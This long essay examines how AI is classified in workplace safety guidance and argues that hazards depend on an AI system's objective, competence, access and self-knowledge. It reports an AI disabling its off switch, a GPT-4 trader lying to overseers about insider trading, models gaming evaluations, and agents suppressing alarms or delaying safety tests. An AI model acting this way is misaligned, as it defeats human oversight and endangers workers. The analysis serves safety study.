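In one definition, people define the objectives of an AI system, while in the other, the agent acts on "its" goals. The difference may just be loose drafting, but it raises a question for a safety study, because a system can end up pursuing something slightly different from what its owners wrote down.

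The committee explains in the standard's introduction that terms such as "understanding" and "knowledge" aren't meant to anthropomorphise AI, and that some systems can simulate these characteristics in a rudimentary way. It wants categories of AI to help buyers compare products on properties such as reliability, safety and security. The standard has separate clauses on autonomy, controllability and predictability, and its overview of how AI systems function covers predictions, then decisions, then actions. These headings would give a safety engineer better questions than the four types do. A separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, deals with AI in functional safety. The standard costs money and the commercial explainers are free, which may affect which a busy practitioner reads.

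### A risk matrix that includes the four types

*An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for helping benefit-risk assessment* (Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest case of the suspected error. The Toulouse group behind it, which includes specialists in law, ethics and medicine, wanted to give developers, regulators and users a common way to classify AI products before judging their benefits and risks. They focused on health care but thought other sectors could use the scheme too. They took the four types from Hintze's article and considered them relevant because they "inform about potential inherent risks". They hoped that each type might eventually have its own basic technical, organisational and legal standards.

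The group then added detail that Hintze hadn't given. This table condenses the abilities they credited to each type.

| Ability | Reactive machine | Limited memory | Theory of mind | Self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses external data to decide how to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps data for up to 45 days | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps data for longer | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
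| Uses past experience | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understands people's expectations and emotions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interacts socially with people | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is self-aware and sentient | No | No | No | Yes |
| Interacts with other devices | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

Some of these entries are hard to apply. A customer service chatbot interacts socially with people, so it would have to count as theory of mind, a type that the popular explainers describe as not yet built. The table has no row for goals, and its closest row to control over equipment is interaction with other devices. Chassang and colleagues consider this interaction certain only for a self-aware machine, although a very simple program can open a valve.

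The four types then became one of eight columns in a matrix. The other seven cover the broad kind of intelligence, the level of thinking, the learning method, the range of tasks, predictability, how independently the product behaves and what its output is for. An assessor places the product in each column. The group wrote that "it can be assumed" that products in categories further down the columns carry higher risks. Theory of mind and self-consciousness are at the bottom of the types column, and "conscious acts" is at the bottom of the column for the output's purpose.

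The group offered no evidence for this assumption. Parts of it are reasonable, since an unpredictable system that makes its own decisions probably does need more care than a predictable one that follows fixed commands. But the group also treated consciousness as a risk in itself, and it gave no rule for weighing one column of the matrix against another, so an assessor whose product is low in one column and high in the next has to work out the overall risk alone.

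Chassang and colleagues understood that existing systems pursue goals. They described five classes of software agent, from simple reflex agents, which follow if-then rules, to agents that learn. Goal-based agents, such as satellite navigation, choose the option that gets them as close as possible to a desired state. Utility-based agents also measure how well each option would serve the goal. The group also noted that mistakes matter more when a device can strongly affect its surroundings. Yet their form has a column for the four types and none for agent class or power to affect surroundings. This shows that people can know what makes a system hazardous and still leave it off a form that others will fill in, though it doesn't show that the four types displaced the other two items.

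The paper also describes a small, informal test of two proposed labels, "crystallised" for AI that applies stored knowledge and "fluid" for AI that can handle new problems. The group tried the labels on people around them who had no particular AI skills. These people associated "crystallised AI" with something guided and easier to control, and "fluid AI" with something more autonomous that called for caution. The group didn't report how many people they asked, and acknowledged that their study wasn't extensive.

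The matrix is only one stage of the assessment. Assessors must also record their reasons, check the product against ethical principles and the law, and keep it off the market if it still has serious risks that nobody can contain or reduce. A careful team could therefore discover a dangerous goal at a later stage. The group planned to try the matrix on real health technologies in later papers, so the 2021 paper doesn't show how it works in practice.

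### A financial paper that uses the list and still finds the hazards

The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) used almost the same list without making the error. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, they kept the first three types and replaced self-awareness with artificial general intelligence. They admitted that sorting AI into four types might be an oversimplification. They put ChatGPT and self-driving cars under limited memory and thought the two types that already exist could support most uses of AI in finance.

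On the next page they asked how anyone can know that an AI system is doing what it is supposed to. Their first example is EURISKO, a 1980s program that beat every human opponent in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Nobody had told it not to, because a human admiral would not need to be told. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three wins and eventually told its creator, Douglas Lenat, to stay away.

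Their later examples are closer to a supervisor's work. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, a trading system built on the language model GPT-4 received an illegal stock tip, traded on it and lied to its overseers, who had told it that insider trading was unacceptable. In another, by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs told to maximise profit soon settled on prices that suppressed competition. Danielsson and Uthemann also blame the crash of 1987, when markets lost 23% in a day, on trading programs that sold as prices fell and so drove them down further. All of these systems would fall under the lowest two types, and in each case the harm came from how the system pursued an objective or followed its trading rules.

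Danielsson and Uthemann thought a higher type of AI could make some things safer. They expected an AI with theory of mind to explain its decisions to officials and predict how people would react to them, which would make it valuable in a financial crisis. They also thought it could help with badly specified objectives. In their view, the types describe what a system might be able to do, and a system's place on the list doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

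The list probably did no harm because the two authors also had the idea, taken from Russell and Norvig's work, of AI as a rational agent that maximises something. Economists are used to asking what bankers and traders are trying to maximise and what happens when their incentives are bad, and the two authors asked the same of software. A health and safety officer who has learned only the four types may not have a comparable idea to use. The paper is therefore good evidence that the list doesn't force anyone into the error, but weaker evidence about how it affects people with different training.

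### Guidance sorted by technology

AIHA, an American association for people who protect workers' health, offers the best practitioner guidance on goals. Its *Using AI to Enhance OEHS* (2025) sorts AI by technology, and the main categories include machine learning, computer vision, large language models and agentic AI. The glossary takes several definitions from IBM but has no entries for narrow or general AI.

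AIHA's project team warned that "poorly specified objectives" can set an agent against the priorities of health and safety staff. For example, an agent told to reduce complaints might suppress alarms instead of fixing the cause of the complaints. Existing types of AI could do this without being self-aware. Process engineers will recognise the danger of silent alarms from Buncefield, where a stuck gauge kept the alarms on Tank 912 from sounding as the tank filled.

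The team also noted that agents often need high-level access to building controls and staff databases, so an attacker who took one over could disable safety interlocks, the devices that stop equipment from running in an unsafe state. The team expected staff to lose skills if agents took over routine hazard recognition. They also thought it could be hard to work out afterwards why an agent had switched on a ventilation fan or withheld a work permit.

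AIHA and the National Safety Council wrote for much the same profession within about a year of each other, but only AIHA named AI with the wrong goal as a hazard. Two documents can't show whether this is because of how AIHA sorted AI. Length could also explain it, since AIHA's guidance is 28 pages long and has room for a section on agents, while the Council gave each term a few lines.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Guidance for UK Occupational Health* (Healey, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) contains no list of AI types. Users score each item on a checklist from one to three for severity and for likelihood, then multiply the two scores. The guidance defines a high-risk tool as one likely to produce errors, bias or misuse because of poor design, lack of testing or unclear boundaries. Goals come up only in the glossary, which defines reinforcement learning as a method in which an agent learns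 to maximise a reward. The glossary also wrongly describes DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of language models, as a search engine, so leaving out the popular lists doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Training courses and a thesis

Classifying AI by use can also mislead people. In the University of Illinois Chicago training slides *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Occupational Safety and Health (OSH) 101*, Darabi (2025) divides safety applications into real-time monitoring and control, planning, education, and fully automated systems with no worker in the loop. For the last group, Darabi writes that removing the human "means no worker safety hazards are experienced".

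That is wrong for most workplaces. People clean and repair automated equipment, and others work next door to it. Few of the people injured at Buncefield could have been controlling the tank. The National Safety Council gives better advice, warning that automation may shift risk rather than eliminate it. Other parts of the slides are more useful. Darabi draws an AI system as an agent that receives information from sensors and acts on its environment through actuators, the parts that move or switch things. This picture naturally raises the question of what the system can act on.

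The narrow-to-superintelligent list also appears in academic work on workplace safety. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Workplace Health and Safety*, Wichmann's master's thesis from New Zealand, takes all three levels from a review of AI in construction. Wichmann draws on Goertzel and Pennachin to describe general AI as having "a degree of self-understanding" and autonomous control of itself. But within a few pages, the thesis also covers existing planning software, which chooses and orders its actions to reach an objective, and describes most AI as built around optimisation. The introduction names hazards that don't depend on a system's level in the list, including isolation from colleagues, unpredictable systems and workers who stop noticing dangers because they rely on the technology.

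Some safety publications compare AI with minds without using a list of types. In Croner's *Health and 'SAIfety'*, Chris Wagstaff, the consultancy's health and safety director, says AI performs functions "that we associate with sentient minds". He thinks health and safety is a hard subject for AI because AI lacks emotional, ethical and creative awareness. An interviewee in the American Society of Safety Professionals' *How Artificial Intelligence Is Impacting Workplace Safety and Health* says AI demonstrates intelligence but is "not actually intelligent". This is close to Searle's distinction, and it leads to an ordinary warning that poor data will produce poor results. Remarks like these could also lead practitioners to associate danger with minds.

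### Process safety without types

Process safety writers mostly treat AI as an adviser that may be wrong. Frank, in *AI and Process Safety*, gives examples of errors in AI answers to technical questions and urges caution, especially for less experienced staff. PSM Report's *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* recommends that engineers ask whether they would sign their name to the AI's analysis if they knew an investigator or an opposing expert would read it after an accident. If an AI tool suggests a cause that a HAZOP team has overlooked, the team still has to check it.

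In *Ethics and AI*, McDermid, a professor of software engineering who sits on HSE's board, describes asking ChatGPT for a procedure to isolate a valve and getting quite a good one. But when McDermid asked for an official accident report, ChatGPT invented a cause and a remedy that the company had supposedly already carried out. Anyone who filed that report could have missed the real lesson and left the hazard in place. Engineers can guard against this by checking the text, without knowing what type of AI produced it.

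Checking text isn't enough once the AI controls equipment. McDermid imagines taking a program that has learned to run one chemical plant with less energy and using it at a plant with a different layout, where it could worsen existing hazards or create new ones. He also describes a driverless vehicle on a plant site that was trained on pictures without high-visibility clothing. Its software may not detect such clothing easily, even though people do. In both examples the system faces conditions it hasn't learned to handle, which is the kind of failure the National Safety Council warns about. McDermid doesn't discuss the opposite case, in which the program has an accurate model of the new plant and saves energy by running it closer to its limits.

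In October 2024 the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the British professional body, held a discussion of AI in plant control. Participants reported that AI was already common in design and monitoring but had much less often been given executive control, though companies clearly wanted to move that way. IChemE's *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024) describes one promising practice, running a HAZOP on the AI with its developer in the room, but this takes so much of the developer's time that it might not work on a large scale. The participants disagreed about how to respond to "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, but agreed that industry depends too heavily on a few technology companies.

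American occupational safety specialists also start from the process. Vietas (2022), in *Keeping Pace with the Revolution*, advises practitioners to find out which AI systems support critical or dangerous processes, watch those systems operate, talk to the programmers and look for ways the systems could fail. He adds that people should be able to override or disable every system. Sadowski, in *Some Principles for Understanding AI Hazards in the Workplace*, imagines a chemical factory where an algorithm controls the reactions, ventilation and vehicles and sends workers instructions through their phones, and asks how a practitioner should identify the hazards there. Both work for NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety research, which now has its own framework for identifying AI hazards.

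British bodies take a similar approach. HSE regulates AI wherever it affects health and safety in the workplaces it covers, mostly under a 1974 law that sets objectives without prescribing how to reach them. IOSH told the International Labour Conference that organisations should put human needs, transparency and responsible oversight first (reported in Boocock, 2026, *AI must be people-first to make work safer, IOSH warns*).

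### General AI as a present concern

Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, want controls on general AI before anyone builds it, because they expect controls designed afterwards to come too late. They worry, for example, about a general AI in charge of a road network, which would have to balance safety against efficiency, cost, the environment and public relations, and might drop some of these aims to make the problem manageable. This danger comes from the system's goals, and existing software can face the same kind of conflict on a smaller scale, but the example ties the danger to a future type of AI. Others in the field doubt that general AI is possible, or worry more about people who overtrust existing products, such as drivers who climb into the back seat because the car seems to be driving itself.

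The trade press has told safety practitioners that the most capable AI already falls within their job. The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard* covers the International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with help from more than 100 experts. According to the article, AI agents that "pursue goals with limited oversight" are already used in research, software engineering and customer service. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in software, so a cyberattack could disrupt a chemical process or harm a patient.

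The article also describes a hazard that depends on functional self-knowledge. Some models can distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation, so a system may look safe in the laboratory and behave differently on the shop floor. The article compares the broader gap between test results and real performance to a safety device that passes its approval tests and fails in the field. This matters to practitioners who rely on a supplier's test results, whether or not the model is conscious.

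The Safety Mag article uses "general-purpose AI" for models that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as writing code, making images and operating other software. The National Safety Council tells practitioners that general AI doesn't exist and that today's safety concerns have nothing to do with it. A hurried reader who had just seen the Council's glossary could take the two terms to mean the same thing and dismiss the article as speculation. These models also don't fit the Council's definitions well. They do far more than a few limited tasks, so they aren't narrow in its sense, but they can't yet do every intellectual task that a human can.

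### How typical these documents are

The table compares the documents that give enough detail to show how they sort AI, whether they link danger to a type, and how they treat goals.

| Source | How it sorts AI | Danger attached to a type | Treatment of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Safety Council | Narrow and general | Narrow AI fails outside its training conditions | In the definition of agents, but not among their risks |
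| Wichmann | Narrow, general and superintelligent | None given with the list | Under planning and optimisation |
| Chassang and colleagues | Four types and seven other scales | Rises towards self-consciousness | Discussed, but not in the matrix |
| Danielsson and Uthemann | Four types, with general AI at the top | None | Central to the argument |
| AIHA | By technology | Four kinds of risk from agents | Poorly specified objectives are a hazard |
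| Darabi | By use | No worker hazards from full automation | Not discussed |
| Healey and colleagues | No type list | None | Only in the definition of reinforcement learning |
| IChemE | No type list | None | Not discussed |
| McDermid | No type list | None | Optimisation, mainly as a benefit |
| The Safety Mag | General-purpose AI and agents | Cyberattacks, unreliable output and misuse | In the description of agents |

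Only Chassang and colleagues tie danger to self-awareness, and they weren't writing mainly for people who run plants or building sites. Neglect of goals is more common, and it occurs with and without a type list, which counts against the lists being its main cause. A list could still make existing neglect worse.

These ten documents are not a representative sample of what safety practitioners read. They are all in English, most come from the United States and Britain, and people can read them without enrolling on a course. They don't include suppliers' presentations or companies' own training, where a practitioner may well first hear about AI. They also don't give readership figures, so a table with one row for each document doesn't show how influential they are.

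Paid courses may matter more than any of these sources. Phoenix Health & Safety's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Occupational Safety* (2026) announced a course on applying AI in safety work, approved by NEBOSH, a British examining body whose certificates many safety jobs require. The teaching slides and test questions from courses like this would be better evidence than a glossary, because people have to learn that material to get the certificate.

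## Does the danger of an AI system depend on self-awareness?

Chassang and colleagues assumed, without giving evidence, that AI products carry more risk the closer they come to self-consciousness. Several of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI think those dangers have little to do with consciousness. They argue that a system does harm through the actions it selects, that the harm depends on what outcome those actions serve and what they can affect, and that none of this requires the system to feel anything. Their argument is convincing about conscious experience, but the popular lists also use "self-aware" for functional self-knowledge, the information a system has about itself, which can matter a good deal to how dangerous the system is.

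### Harm without experience

*AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes a thought experiment by Stuart Russell. Someone hands you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You study the code and work out that running it will kill everyone. Then you learn that the program will also be conscious while it runs. Russell's point is that you have no reason to change your prediction. Similarly, an engineer who has worked out that a sequence of valve movements will overfill a tank has no reason to change that prediction on learning that the program controlling the valves is conscious.

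The physicist Max Tegmark gives a more ordinary example in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car has experiences. Tegmark attributes part of the confusion to the belief that machines can't have goals. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in a narrow sense, because the simplest way to explain its flight is that it aims to hit a target. Its lack of any sense of purpose doesn't make it less dangerous. Later versions of Hintze's list moved wanting up to the self-aware level, which leaves out this kind of goal.

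Competence doesn't require experience either, at least as these writers define it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Chess programs and missiles plainly have some of this skill, and people can measure how often they succeed without first deciding whether they experience anything. This is a reply to critics who might object that the definition alone settles the matter.

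Bostrom's next premise is the "orthogonality thesis", that a system's intelligence and its final goal can vary independently. A highly intelligent system could therefore have the goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that is strongly motivated to become unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom doesn't claim that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose.

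Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily recognise that its goal was worthless or harmful and give it up. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly without that understanding.

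Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* for a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. Safety practitioners only have to accept a much weaker claim, that a capable program may aim at something slightly different from what its owner wants. AIHA's hypothetical agent, for example, suppressed alarms to reduce complaints.

### How a harmless goal leads to harmful steps

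In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives", such as acquiring computing power and other resources, whatever their designers had built them to do. Bostrom developed the idea into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate steps help with nearly any final goal, so many different agents will probably take them. He discussed five:

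- staying in operation;
- keeping the same final goal;
- reasoning better;
- developing better technology;
- gaining resources.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist through willpower. He compared these steps to filing a tax return, which most people do because failing to would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. The same reasoning applies to a machine that feels nothing.

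In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell calls the film version of the danger, in which machine consciousness spontaneously turns evil, "just silly". His example is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, which it can't do once somebody has switched it off. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of that happening before it gets back, and nothing else can go wrong. The robot can raise its chance of success from 90% to 100% by disabling its off switch, and it doesn't need to fear death or value its own survival to work that out.

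This calculation leads to danger only if some of the useful steps hurt people. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) found three theses in Bostrom's argument, only two of which he had defended explicitly, and attributed the danger to "good tricks" of reasoning that aren't benign. Disabling an off switch is one such trick, while gathering information is often harmless.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paper clips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that all of them met the specification. Each check would achieve less than the one before. But if checking had no downside for the agent and it had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop.

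Whether an agent takes these steps also depends on its circumstances. It has a reason to stay in operation only if its goal extends into the future, and it may not find extra resources worth pursuing, especially if equally powerful rivals already hold them. In the same article, Russell proposes changing the objective itself. The robot would aim to serve human values, but it would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from people's choices.

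A simple example shows why this could protect the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner presses it only when the plan is bad, the bad outcomes count as zero and the robot can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so it does better by letting the owner stop it. The advantage shrinks if the owner often presses the switch at the wrong moment.

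Neither coffee robot is conscious, and they may be equally skilled. One is more dangerous than the other because of its objective.

The strength of these arguments is open to dispute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found them "intuitively compelling" but mainly philosophical, and tried to formalise them mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. A sceptical post on the Utrecht University blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), criticised the picture of a chess computer that treats people and resources as obstacles or tools for winning. Deep Blue, a real chess computer, never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, which gives the sceptics some support.

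A system can protect itself only if it can take some action that affects whether it keeps running, and if its programming or training connects that action with success. Deep Blue had the goal of winning at chess, but it searched only through chess moves, so it couldn't plan to prevent someone from unplugging it. An office robot that can reach its own switch might meet both conditions. Practitioners therefore can't assume that a system will protect itself just because it has a goal. They need to look at what it can do and what it has learned.

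### Champions at the lowest level

Hintze put Deep Blue and AlphaGo at the lowest of his four levels, although both were better than the best human players at finding winning moves. Self-driving cars are one level higher because, according to Robohub, they track the speed and direction of nearby vehicles for a short time. This order suits Hintze's purpose, which is to compare how much of the world a machine represents. It would be a poor ranking of skill, because it puts both programs below cars that in 2016 still had trouble with ordinary traffic.

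Hintze had fair reason not to be too impressed by champion programs such as Deep Blue, since they can't easily transfer their skill to other tasks. VanRullen uses Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which measures how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments. Deep Blue scores badly by that measure, so the four levels may loosely follow how broad a system's abilities are.

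For a hazard study, though, the relevant skill is usually the system's ability to do the task its owner has given it. A program that can only time valve movements may still time them better than any operator, and it will be just as effective if somebody gives it the wrong target. The consistency that Hintze valued in reactive machines doesn't help here, because a consistent machine with the wrong target goes wrong every time.

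A system can also change level without becoming more or less competent. AlphaGo learned from past games, so it ranks one level higher under Joshi's broader definition of limited memory, even though its play is the same.

In *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (2020), Aliman, Elands and colleagues proposed a classification that explicitly separates consciousness from danger. Type II systems, which are hypothetical, would act deliberately and consciously and could consider what they might have done differently. Type I covers everything else, including all the AI that existed at the time. The researchers wrote that Type II systems "are not per se more dangerous", nor necessarily more intelligent. A superintelligent Type I system could still threaten humanity's survival, for instance if its designers gave it the wrong objective and let it operate worldwide.

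The group considered betrayal the one danger unique to Type II, because it takes intent and, in their view, only a conscious system can truly betray people. They accepted that a badly designed Type I system might seem treacherous and do enormous damage, in which case the distinction would be unlikely to matter to people living near the plant.

Their scheme also has a weakness, because its definition of Type II relies on the assumption that a system able to ask detailed "what if" questions about itself and others would also be conscious. Planning software already compares the results of different actions, so an assessor might find it hard to tell where Type II begins.

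### Harm with no goal behind it

Much of the harm AI does today comes from error, misuse or over-reliance, and a practitioner who looked only for dangerous goals would miss it. ChatGPT invented the findings of an accident report for McDermid, an error that can be explained without assuming it was trying to mislead him. Aliman and colleagues' examples of Type I risk include commands that a system misinterprets, attackers who tamper with its data, and a stray change to a single bit in memory. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that attention to human extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the dangers AI now poses to society.

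None of these harms requires self-awareness either, so they don't support the idea that danger rises with it. But they show that "what is it trying to achieve?" is too narrow a question. The dangerous goal is the criminal's when a criminal uses AI to attack a factory, and there may be no dangerous goal at all when tired staff accept a wrong answer.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier goes further in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, arguing that the danger lies in the actuator, not the software that controls it. He imagines small, cheap drones that can kill people. In one version teenagers or terrorists send them out, and in another an AI system does. Lanier thinks it makes little difference who or what sends them, and that even a random process would be a problem if there were enough drones. He wants society to control the drones instead of worrying about the algorithm.

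Lanier's argument will appeal to process engineers, because a shutoff valve works the same way whatever overfills the tank. But Lanier underrates competence. A capable system might take an afternoon to find the one sequence of commands that defeats a plant's protections, while random button-pressing would take a very long time. The actuator may also be hard to locate. Tegmark points out that a sufficiently intelligent system would need only an internet connection, not a robot body, because it could pay or persuade people to act for it. An engineer who counts only the valves wired directly to the software could therefore miss an operator who does whatever the software recommends.

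### When self-knowledge matters

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test. The cars ran cleanly during the test and polluted far more on the road. The software had a crude kind of functional self-knowledge that made the test results worthless, though nobody thinks it was conscious.

AI researchers use the term "situational awareness" for a more flexible version of this ability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a model that can correctly report which company made it, or recognise when people are evaluating it, and treats this as separate from whether the model experiences anything. An unconscious system that suspected it was being tested could behave well only during the test, so its results would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in actual use.

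Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them, but a trained model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. A buyer therefore can't rely on the supplier to know about it. A plant could compare the system's behaviour in trials with records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

A system's beliefs about itself may also matter. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) presents a case for building AI that is provably not conscious. One of its arguments concerns a "utility monster", a being that would gain so much from resources that, under some moral theories, it should get all of them. An AI system that believed it was conscious might conclude that it was such a being and that it was right to put AI first, even if people died as a result. The danger in this example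 comes from the belief, so a system that felt nothing but wrongly believed it was conscious could reach the same conclusion. The paper also acknowledges that problems of safety and misuse would remain even if an AI system were proved unconscious.

Hintze's fourth level therefore includes something that matters for safety. However, the level also requires consciousness and is labelled as one that no existing machine has reached. A practitioner who accepts that label may never ask whether a product can recognise its acceptance test.

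### Consciousness and agency

Some philosophers think that a being without experience can't really be an agent. Carissa Véliz's paper *Moral zombies*, whose abstract the blog Ethical Psychology (2021) reproduced, argues that algorithms aren't moral agents. Its title refers to imaginary creatures physically identical to people but without inner experience. Véliz may well be right, and that would matter when a court has to decide who is to blame for an accident. But a team listing hazards beforehand has to include anything that could cause harm, such as a runaway lorry, even if it isn't a moral agent.

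A stronger version of the objection is that some abilities depend on experience. Vinding argues in *Consciousness* that an unconscious system couldn't contribute first-hand observations to the science of the mind, since it would have no experiences to report. Even if this is correct, such a system could still have almost all the abilities it would need to control a refinery and cause harm by doing it badly.

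VanRullen considers a more serious possibility, which he calls "conscious supremacy". Reasoning, forming concepts or monitoring one's own thinking may depend on the same processes that produce consciousness. If so, developers who wanted the most capable systems would build conscious ones, whether they meant to or not, and the most dangerous systems would tend to be conscious. Consciousness would then be a sign of danger, but the harm would still come from the system's capability.

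VanRullen also describes how consciousness might make AI safer. A system that could feel might have empathy for people and avoid hurting them. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom he quotes, thinks computers without this capacity are "sociopaths", and at least two companies say they want to develop conscious AI partly to reduce the danger. But VanRullen points out that humans are conscious and still invented nuclear weapons, and that conscious AI might turn against people who mistreated it.

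A common argument, which Rieck makes in *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)*, is that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for dangerous AI. That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out an effect on risk. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, yet it makes lung cancer much more likely. Consciousness could similarly raise or lower the danger of AI, but nobody has good evidence yet that it does either, so there is no basis for counting it as an extra hazard in a risk matrix.

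### More capable, and no clearer about consciousness

VanRullen asks what would happen if someone could magically add consciousness to an existing AI system without changing its abilities. In a version revised in May 2026, he answers that the result would be a conscious being about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse, which would hardly threaten humanity. By then, this comparison was already becoming hard to defend as a description of what AI systems could do.

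In April 2026 an AI model became the first in the British government's tests to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company, had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target, but AI models have still become much more competent at hacking since the spring.

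Whether AI is conscious remains an open question. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts from the premise that the experts don't know. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (August 2026) treats the uncertainty as hard to resolve and recommends studying instead whether an AI system's states could be good or bad for the system.

The institute could measure the danger without knowing whether the models are conscious. If VanRullen's hypothetical magic made GPT-6.2 Astra conscious and changed nothing else, the network would be just as vulnerable. The hacking result doesn't prove that the models lack experience, though, and if conscious supremacy is true, their growing competence might even be weak evidence that they have it.

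### Four questions to keep apart

An AI system can be dangerous without conscious experience, and how dangerous it is depends on at least four things that a practitioner can ask about separately: its objective, competence, access and functional self-knowledge. This claim is narrower than "self-awareness doesn't matter", and these objections don't refute it. The table applies the four factors to systems that no one has shown to be conscious.

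| System | Objective | Competence | Access | Functional self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Win at chess | Beat the world champion | Moves in a chess game | Almost none |
| Heat-seeking missile | Hit a target | High, at one task | Its steering and warhead | Very little |
| Volkswagen's diesel software | Run cleanly in tests, with less restraint on the road | High, at one task | The engine's controls | Recognised official tests |
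| Russell's coffee robot (imaginary) | Fetch coffee | High | Its surroundings and its own off switch | Knows that people can switch it off |

Deep Blue was highly competent at chess but did no harm, because it could affect only a game. A missile is far less clever but can kill people. Volkswagen's software had limited access and was not very intelligent, but because it could recognise an emissions test, cars that broke the law stayed on sale for years.

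The answers can also change after a company has bought a system. For example, the fuel depot might start with a chatbot that answers questions about tank levels and later let it open the valves too. That would change the chatbot's access, but not which of the four types it belongs to or what, if anything, it feels.

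## What happens when a plant's hazards are sorted by AI type?

This example and its figures are invented. A chemical company lets an AI agent run a reactor. The agent plans production, sets the temperature within limits the engineers chose, and schedules maintenance. The company scores the agent on the reactor's output. A separate automatic shutdown cuts off the feed if the reactor gets too hot. The agent can't alter the shutdown, but it chooses when technicians test it.

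Real products are moving in this direction. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a control system that makes "automated decisions" to optimise production. Honeywell demonstrated it as a proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The article doesn't mention any control over safety tests.

The reactor's agent is "limited memory" on the popular lists because it uses past data, and "narrow" because it runs one reactor. A review team that starts from those labels asks what usually goes wrong with such systems, such as whether a thermometer could send the agent a false reading or whether the agent could give a wrong answer in new conditions. The team finds two thermometers that check each other and a six-month trial in which every temperature stayed within its limits, so it approves the agent.

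### The arithmetic

Before the plant used the agent, the operators kept the reactor well below its temperature limit, and it needed the shutdown about once every ten years. The shutdown fails on one demand in a hundred, so the accident rate was 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

The agent runs the reactor hotter to speed up the reaction and raise output. It never exceeds its limits, but a small cooling fault that used to be harmless can now heat the reactor enough that the shutdown has to act. Demands on the shutdown rise to one a year, and the accident rate becomes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year.

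The agent can also affect the failure probability. A shutdown valve may stick without anyone noticing until a test or a real emergency reveals it. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes on reliability, derives the usual approximation. If hidden faults arise at a rate *λ* and technicians test the shutdown at intervals of *T*, the chance that it is broken climbs from zero just after a test to about *λT* just before the next. The average is

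PFD = *λT* / 2.

At the invented plant, *λ* is 0.02 a year and the tests are a year apart, which gives the original failure probability of 0.01. Each test interrupts production, and the site's rules allow up to two years between tests, so the agent doubles the interval. This raises the failure probability to 0.02. The accident rate is now 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year, twenty times the starting rate.

| What the agent changes | Demands a year | Years between tests | Failure probability | Accidents a year (simple formula) | Accidents a year (more exact) |
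|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Delays tests | 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
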